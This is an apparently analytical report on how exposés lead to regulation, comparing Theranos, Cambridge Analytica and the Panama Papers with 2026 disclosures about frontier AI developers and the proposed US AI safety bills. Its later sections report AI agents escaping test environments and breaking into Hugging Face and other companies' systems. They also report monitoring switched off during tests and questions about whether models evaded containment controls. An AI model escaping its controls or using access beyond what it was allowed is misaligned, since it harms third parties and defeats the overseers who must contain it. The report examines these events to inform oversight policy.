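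In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced that autumn and concluded that practices at Theranos's laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's approval, fined the company and banned Holmes from running a laboratory for at least two years, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported. The company had to withdraw or correct tens of thousands of test results.

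The criminal cases took much longer. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four charges of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients, one of whom had received a false positive result for HIV. A second jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, on all twelve charges, including those involving patients. Piedmont Exedra's *‘Half-truths and outright lies’* gives their prison terms as 135 months for Holmes and 155 for Balwani. The court also ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, based on investors' losses. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

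### The gap in the rules on blood tests

American law divides oversight of medical tests between two agencies. CMS checks how a laboratory works, including its staff, records and quality control. The FDA reviews test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. The FDA had long claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, but generally chose not to use it. Theranos ran its tests in its own laboratory, so it could sell them before anyone outside the company had checked that they worked.

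Theranos said it wanted this gap closed. In its response to the inspection, it called itself the only company that had volunteered for stronger oversight, including FDA review of its tests. The FDA had cleared only one of them, a herpes test.

Three House Democrats, including Diana DeGette of Colorado, opened an inquiry in June 2016, according to RAPS's *Democrats Tell FDA, CMS to Hand Over Theranos Data*. Their party was in the minority, so they could ask for documents but not subpoena them. DeGette and the Republican Larry Bucshon later sponsored the VALID Act, which would have required FDA approval for the riskiest new tests, whoever made them. University hospitals objected that the cost would force them to stop offering tests for rare diseases.

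In June 2022 a Senate committee added the VALID Act to the bill renewing the FDA's fees, as reformers had done with drug safety measures in 2007. This time congressional leaders dropped the reform to get the fees renewed before they expired. Supporters then tried to attach it to the year-end spending bill but failed again.

The FDA tried to close the gap without Congress. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have brought laboratory-developed tests under its medical device regulations over four years. Laboratory groups sued, and one called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab" (quoted in Foley & Lardner, *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*). On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule, ruling that Congress had not given the agency this authority. He relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which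 judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes (Ropes & Gray, *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule*, 2025). The government did not appeal (Levenson, 2025). The FDA had lost its tobacco rules in a similar way 25 years earlier.

Existing law was enough to catch Theranos, as opponents of FDA review can fairly say, but only after patients had been receiving unreliable results for about two years and two junior employees had risked being sued. FDA review would at least have required Theranos to show the agency its data before selling the tests, though it might not have stopped a company willing to fake a demonstration.

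### Cambridge Analytica and the missing privacy law

In March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, was their main source. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz app. Only about 270,000 people installed it, but at the time Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people.

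The consultancy had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. There is little evidence that it used the data to swing the election, although many people concluded that it did. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm's methods were mostly standard and its own staff had doubted some of its claims. The case against Facebook was stronger, because Facebook had known about the data since 2015 and had accepted a promise that it would be deleted.

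Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress that April. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a privacy agreement it had signed in 2012. The fine was by far the largest privacy penalty in American history and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The settlement also required outside assessments of the company's privacy practices. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it didn't change Facebook's business model. Facebook's share price rose on the day news of the fine leaked.

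No federal privacy law followed, although both parties said they wanted one. They disagreed about preemption, meaning whether the federal law should override state privacy laws. Companies wanted one national standard, while California's politicians did not want to lose their state's stronger law. The parties also disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. Consumer groups argued that a small agency could never police every company, and businesses feared many lawsuits over minor mistakes.

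In 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a compromise bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws but allowed some private lawsuits after a delay. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, objected that it offered less protection than the law in her home state, California, and the full House never voted on it. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 she helped write a second bill with broader rights to sue, but House Republican leaders opposed it, and a committee cancelled its vote at the last minute.

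States did much more. In June 2018, three months after the story broke, California passed a privacy law that lets residents see and delete the data companies hold about them and refuse its sale. The scandal helped, but Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had already paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure on the November ballot. He would withdraw it if legislators passed a law acceptable to him by late June, and they did so with no votes against. By 2025 about twenty states had general privacy laws, though nearly all of them leave enforcement to state officials.

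### The Panama Papers and company ownership

Unlike the other two exposures, the Panama Papers led to a federal law on the main problem they exposed. In April 2016 more than 100 news organisations began publishing stories based on 11.5 million documents belonging to Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm. An anonymous source had given the documents to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which shared them through the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The documents showed how politicians, criminals and many law-abiding rich people held property through companies that did not carry their names. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days.

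Forming an anonymous company was also easy in the United States, where states generally did not ask for a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately owned or controlled it. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on the subject since 2008. The Corporate Transparency Act passed on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, 57 months after the first stories. It required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Supporters expected the reports to help investigators uncover abuses of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*.

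FinCEN expected more than 30 million companies to report their beneficial owners. Reporting began in January 2024, but lawsuits soon interrupted it, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies. On 11 August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

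The act made this possible by letting the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if two other cabinet members agreed that reports from it would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. It did not limit how large a class could be, though legislators presumably had narrow classes in mind.

The Treasury argued that reporting burdened millions of law-abiding owners. That is a reasonable complaint about a law aimed at a small minority, and criminals could lie because nobody routinely checked the reports. But a false report would itself have been a crime, which prosecutors could charge when they couldn't prove money laundering. The exemption also lets foreign criminals avoid reporting by forming an American company.

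Britain and the European Union went further, although both had started before the leak. Britain opened a public register of company owners in 2016 under a 2015 law. For years almost nobody checked the entries, and some were plainly false. Britain began requiring owners and directors to verify their identities in November 2025. The EU had required ownership registers since 2015, and after the leak it passed a law opening them to the public. In 2022 its highest court struck down general public access as a breach of privacy, so a later law gave access to journalists and others with a legitimate interest. Companies still have to report their owners to the registers.

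### Downs's account of public attention

A common explanation for such disappointments is that people lose interest. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle of five stages:

1. A problem exists, but only experts and the people it harms pay attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the way things are.
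4. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting in itself.

He was more optimistic about the last stage than people often assume, writing that agencies and programmes created while interest was high almost always survive. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested this part of his account in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Most policy areas had one clear peak. In the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak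 decade than before it, though for areas that peaked in the 1940s they had only seven earlier years of data. Their count also doesn't measure whether the reorganisations solved any problems.

Of the three exposures, Cambridge Analytica best fits Downs's account. The alarm of 2018 gave way to arguments about cost, since companies use personal data to fund free services, and the state laws kept spreading after national attention faded.

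Fading public interest does not explain the Theranos case well, because the public never lost interest in the company. Carreyrou's book became a best-seller in 2018, and a television drama followed in 2022. But people were interested in its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and few thought about laboratory-developed tests. The VALID Act, which would have regulated those tests, came closest to passing seven years after the first article, when the main pressure came from specialists.

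The Panama Papers don't fit Downs's account well, for two reasons. First, Congress acted long after most Americans had stopped thinking about the leak, so a reform can pass without much public attention if its supporters find the right bill to attach it to. Second, the reporting system Congress created has mostly not survived. Millions of business owners had a reason to complain about the paperwork, while the people who would have benefited from the system were scattered and mostly unaware of it.

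### Early signs of failure

The table below lists signs that a new exposé may lead to little regulation. None of them is decisive, and the last column gives a case where a law or rule followed anyway.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Blame settles on one villain | Theranos: prosecutors pursued Holmes and Balwani, and the testing rules stayed the same | One company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, but Congress changed the rules for all new drugs |
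| A fine closes the matter | Cambridge Analytica: the FTC's $5 billion settlement | The SEC sued WorldCom within two days, and Congress still passed Sarbanes-Oxley |
| No committee owns the subject | Privacy: 44 senators from two committees questioned Zuckerberg for about five minutes each | Ribicoff's hearings on car safety led to a bill that a different committee wrote |
| No bill is ready | Privacy: Congress had no agreed draft in 2018, while California had Mactaggart's ballot measure | The House wrote its aircraft certification bill after investigating the 737 MAX |
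| An unwilling agency controls the rules | Company ownership: the Treasury exempted domestic companies | The FAA issued its rule on safety management systems, though more than a year late |

A villain can also help a campaign. Simonpoli (2023), in a guide to Downs's theory, argues that people find it easier to demand change when they can blame a small group instead of themselves. The danger is that everyone will treat the villain as an exception. Reporters and legislators can guard against this by asking whether another company could legally do the same thing, as was the case with an untested blood test.

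The last sign is the easiest to deal with in advance because it depends on the text of the law. Congress can require an agency to act by a fixed date, as it did with car safety in 1966. But a deadline alone would not have saved the ownership law, which also needed tighter limits on the power to grant exemptions.

### Why famous cases mislead

Six of the eight exposures compared earlier led to a US federal law, but people remember *The Jungle* and *Unsafe at Any Speed* partly because laws followed them.

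Suppose reporters publish 100 serious investigations and 10 of them lead to a law. All 10 become famous, along with 5 of the other 90. A historian who studies only the famous cases will find that 67% of them (10 of 15) led to a law, when the rate for all 100 investigations is 10%.

The same problem affects explanations of why exposure works. Even if every famous success had internal documents and a determined senator, these may not explain the reform, because forgotten investigations may have had them just as often. Including Theranos, Cambridge Analytica and the Panama Papers only partly corrects for this, because they are famous too, and exposures that nobody noticed may have failed for different reasons.

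A fair estimate would require choosing investigations before anyone knew their results and following them for ten years or more. David Protess and his colleagues chose investigations this way, but studied only six. Lists of prize-winning journalism are longer, but judges may favour stories that have already produced results.

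## What has been revealed about frontier AI developers and how governments responded

Most of the earlier cases are famous for the regulation that followed them, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The disclosures about AI developers mostly date from the second half of 2026 and concern AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

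### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, using documents she had obtained, that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

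On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to give up agreements that barred staff from criticizing the company over safety risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the dangers that worried them involved no illegal conduct. The letter did not describe a particular incident.

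The official response was limited. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged employees from reporting to the agency. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the company, but Congress passed no law on the subject that year.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking, and limited who could use it. The year's first forceful government action followed in June, when President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to powerful models.

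On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also describes the result as licensing in practice, and objects that Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

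The government had the power to stop a product and used it about two months after Anthropic's announcement, faster than any law came in the earlier cases. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, and officials can drop the restrictions as easily as they impose them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI did, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article in *Fortune* by three advocates who say they have worked inside a frontier AI developer and help whistleblowers speak out. OpenAI then said its agents had "slipped out of control" and published a technical report.

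That month, Anthropic acknowledged that its agents had also escaped during testing. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents got into three other companies.

The victim of an escape like this is unusually well placed to expose it. A technology company can find an intrusion in its own records and announce it without the developer's permission, whereas a smoker with lung cancer could not show what Brown & Williamson knew. But when a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, outsiders still depend on the developer or its employees to learn about it.

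Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic on 10 August. They asked how the agents had escaped and whether anyone had been watching them, and called for hearings. Those writing to OpenAI, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, also asked whether any models had evaded the controls meant to contain them. Because they were in the minority, the Democrats could not issue subpoenas. OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August.

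### Incidents that OpenAI had not announced

Reporters found more incidents in September. Koch and two co-authors cite Reuters on one involving a German-language wiki, and the *New York Times* on others involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. They say OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators discovered it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

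Companies often investigate a security failure before announcing it, so a delay does not prove concealment. The complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents is more serious, but it is based on one member's social media post and comes from authors who are arguing for stricter oversight.

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report that House Democrats cited in a second letter. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings.

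The employees' account resembles Ed Pierson's warning at Boeing, but a newspaper report of a private conversation is weaker evidence than the internal records that House investigators obtained in the Boeing case. Reuters separately reported that monitoring systems had been switched off during earlier OpenAI tests. This makes the employees' account more plausible but does not confirm what the executives said.

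OpenAI also published a result that partly supports the employees. In late October it said it had replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring systems, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. A known incident is easier to catch than a new one, and a monitor that raises too many false alarms would be of little use. Still, if the result is right, better monitoring might have given staff time to stop the agents.

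In their second letter, the House Democrats said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked the company to continue the pause until there is independent oversight. The pause may have reduced the risk more than anything Congress did that autumn, but it was voluntary.

### Warnings from AI company employees

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

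One bill responded directly to the statement. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how well AI systems can research and develop new ones, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Monitoring alone would give the government more information but no power to intervene.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in the second week of September. One of his reasons was that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). His warning was evidence of what his colleagues believed, not of a particular danger that Anthropic had hidden. Many senior people in the industry had already expressed alarm in public.

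The effect of his resignation is hard to isolate. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, but Rozen attributes the fall to leaders of some of the largest AI companies calling for slower development. The summer's disclosures were also still recent. On 16 September, organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts".

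### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senators were already negotiating a bill when Coxon's resignation became news. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat; and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader.

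Under the terms negotiators were discussing, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release, and a company could challenge the decision in court. The terms would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

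A bill like this would have added outside checking and possibly a power to stop the product. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and preemption had already helped defeat federal privacy bills. The groups that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September wanted states to keep the right to pass stronger laws.

The momentum faded within a day. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. On 14 September Trump said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he might not sign a bill. Congress was far from passing AI safeguards, as Roll Call reported the next day in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

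Other senators tried to bypass the talks. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

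The House was not much further ahead. Its committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The Senate bill was not yet agreed in late September, although some reports that month said it was. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told them there was no bipartisan agreement yet. His committee would not take up a bill until the short session between the election and the new Congress at the earliest.

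### The White House accord

On the day of that report, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are finished.

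Outside checking is better than a developer grading its own tests, and an auditor with good access could find problems that a victim or reporter never would. But the accord is voluntary, so it does not count as formal oversight. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, which also let companies hire their own auditors, the accord carries no legal penalties.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

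OpenAI says the employees it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say they believe contact with outsiders was part of their jobs. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

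The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Disappearing messages could have hidden a breach of confidentiality, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. They also make it harder for either side to prove what was said. Korbak's role explains why he would talk to outsiders, but it doesn't show whether he followed the company's rules. A developer has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model.

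Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Outside auditors often learn what to look for from staff, as KPMG did from Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing a clear rule on what employees may discuss with evaluators.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and the security incidents, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information.

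Constantin describes these requests in detail, but a letter from 20 members has no legal force. When Democrats take control of Congress in January, they will be able to issue subpoenas through its committees.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission already had the power to demand evidence. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

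The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. For example, a developer might have deceived customers if it told them its agents were under control when it knew they were not. Frances Haugen's lawyers made a similar argument to the SEC about Facebook's statements to investors. The deception argument is weaker if a dangerous test harmed an outsider but the developer had said nothing misleading about it, although the agency could still argue that the conduct was unfair.

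The investigation could end in punishment under existing law, or in a settlement that requires outside checks, as the Facebook case did in 2019. But a subpoena only demands evidence, and doesn't show that either company broke the law.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The first of the main frontier AI bills, the FRONTIER Act, was already well advanced when the Hugging Face breach became public. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party. The bill came from a 269-page draft released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

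The breach therefore can't have prompted the bill, but it gave supporters a new argument. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, pointed out in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's tests that week.

The July version would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and to tell the government about critical safety incidents. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would also have needed checks by independent, government-licensed organisations. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

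Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed the public warnings more closely. The senator responded to that week's warnings in a post on 13 September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. He introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Schiff also wrote that he had been hearing about existential risk from AI for years, so September's news probably affected the bill's timing more than his views.

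The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies.

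All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the terms senators were discussing in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer* that openly welcomes the bills, compare them:

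| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Refuse a licence, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside companies | Set binding standards and block a release |

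Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before release. The agents that breached Hugging Face escaped during testing, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered them. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give a victim like Hugging Face a clearer basis for a claim.

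SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. These powers are much broader than testing a finished model, and officials would need to measure progress inside companies well enough to enforce them.

The act's main weakness is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most provisions would take effect in mid-2028. Regulators need time to hire staff and write standards, and AI evaluators don't have decades of established practice to build on, as the audit board created after Enron did. Even so, 18 months is a long time in an industry that released several generations of models in 2026 alone.

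### Which responses have legal force

The next table applies the four kinds of oversight to the federal responses. It leaves out state and EU laws that were already in force.

| Response | Date | Kind of oversight | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | 12 June 2026 | Power to stop the product | Binding, but the models returned on 1 July |
| House Democrats' letters | 10 August and 29 October | None | Requests only |
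| Senate talks | September | Outside checking, possibly a power to stop the product | None; the talks had stalled by 29 September |
| White House accord | 29 September | Outside checking | Voluntary |
| FTC subpoenas | Confirmed in October | Possible punishment under existing law | Binding demand for evidence |
| FRONTIER | 23 July, later revised | Disclosure, outside checking, power to stop the product | Proposal |
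| MONITOR | 3 December | Outside checking, power to stop the product | Proposal |
| SAFE AI | Outline on 19 November, then a draft | Disclosure, outside checking, power to stop the product | Proposal |

Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Democratic control should make hearings and votes easier to get. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

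## Which conditions for regulation frontier AI meets

The earlier cases suggest eight conditions that help an exposure lead to lasting formal oversight. A case doesn't need all of them. For example, Congress passed the 1906 meatpacking law without any leaked company papers. Because the list comes from famous exposures, readers can use it to see which conditions frontier AI meets poorly, but not to estimate how likely a law is.

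| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documents showing what the company knew | Partial | Reporters have described internal warnings at OpenAI, but nobody has published a large set of internal records |
| Harm the public can see and trace to the product | Partial | OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their agents broke into other companies' systems, but few people felt any harm |
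| Protected ways to report | Partial | California protects some AI employees, but Congress has passed no law written for them |
| Investigators with subpoena power | Present | California's attorney general and the FTC have both subpoenaed OpenAI |
| A bill and an agency ready | Partial | Congress has three detailed proposals but no agreed text, and the regulator they describe does not exist |
| An agreed standard to check against | Absent | State laws let each developer write its own safety framework |
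| Companies that gain from regulation or are divided over it | Present | Anthropic supported California's law and OpenAI opposed it |
| Enforcement that lasts | Absent | California's law, the first of its kind in the country, took effect only in January 2026 |

The two missing conditions matter most after a law passes. Congress could therefore pass a law in 2027 and still get weak oversight, as happened with the rules on reporting drug trials.

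### Documents, visible harm and public opinion

The best evidence of what a developer knew is still the second-hand report that two OpenAI employees gave warnings about monitoring. State and federal investigators have since demanded OpenAI's documents, but they usually keep such records private until a case reaches court.

Developers have acknowledged the 2026 break-ins, but most of the known victims were organisations, and what happened to them is harder to picture than a plane crash.

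Even so, people are worried about AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll for their newsletter in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

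Opinion was more evenly divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The polls asked different people different questions, so they don't measure a trend. They also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

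- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results;
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
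- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their framework.

The last duty has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escape its developer's control.

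The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. If an escape injures nobody and causes no catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach may not qualify, depending on how the agents got out.

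Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, reports that legislators also removed a provision on outside audits. The final law requires disclosure and punishes violations, but provides no outside check and no power to stop a model.

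### Who can report safely

SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53, as well as a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. It does not protect leaks to a newspaper or conversations with outside evaluators.

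Other employees in California must rely on an older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by a legal research group, explains that the section protects employees who report legal violations to the government or within the company. A software engineer outside the safety teams could therefore report a false safety statement, but might have no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

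SB 53 protects reports of foreseeable risks and violations of the law, whether or not anyone has been hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it says the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. But the outlet is right that the law leaves out most of the workforce. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that broader protection could expose companies' trade secrets and let some employees abuse the law. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and colleagues, and exempts them from public records requests, so his argument is weaker than it would be if the law protected leaks to the press.

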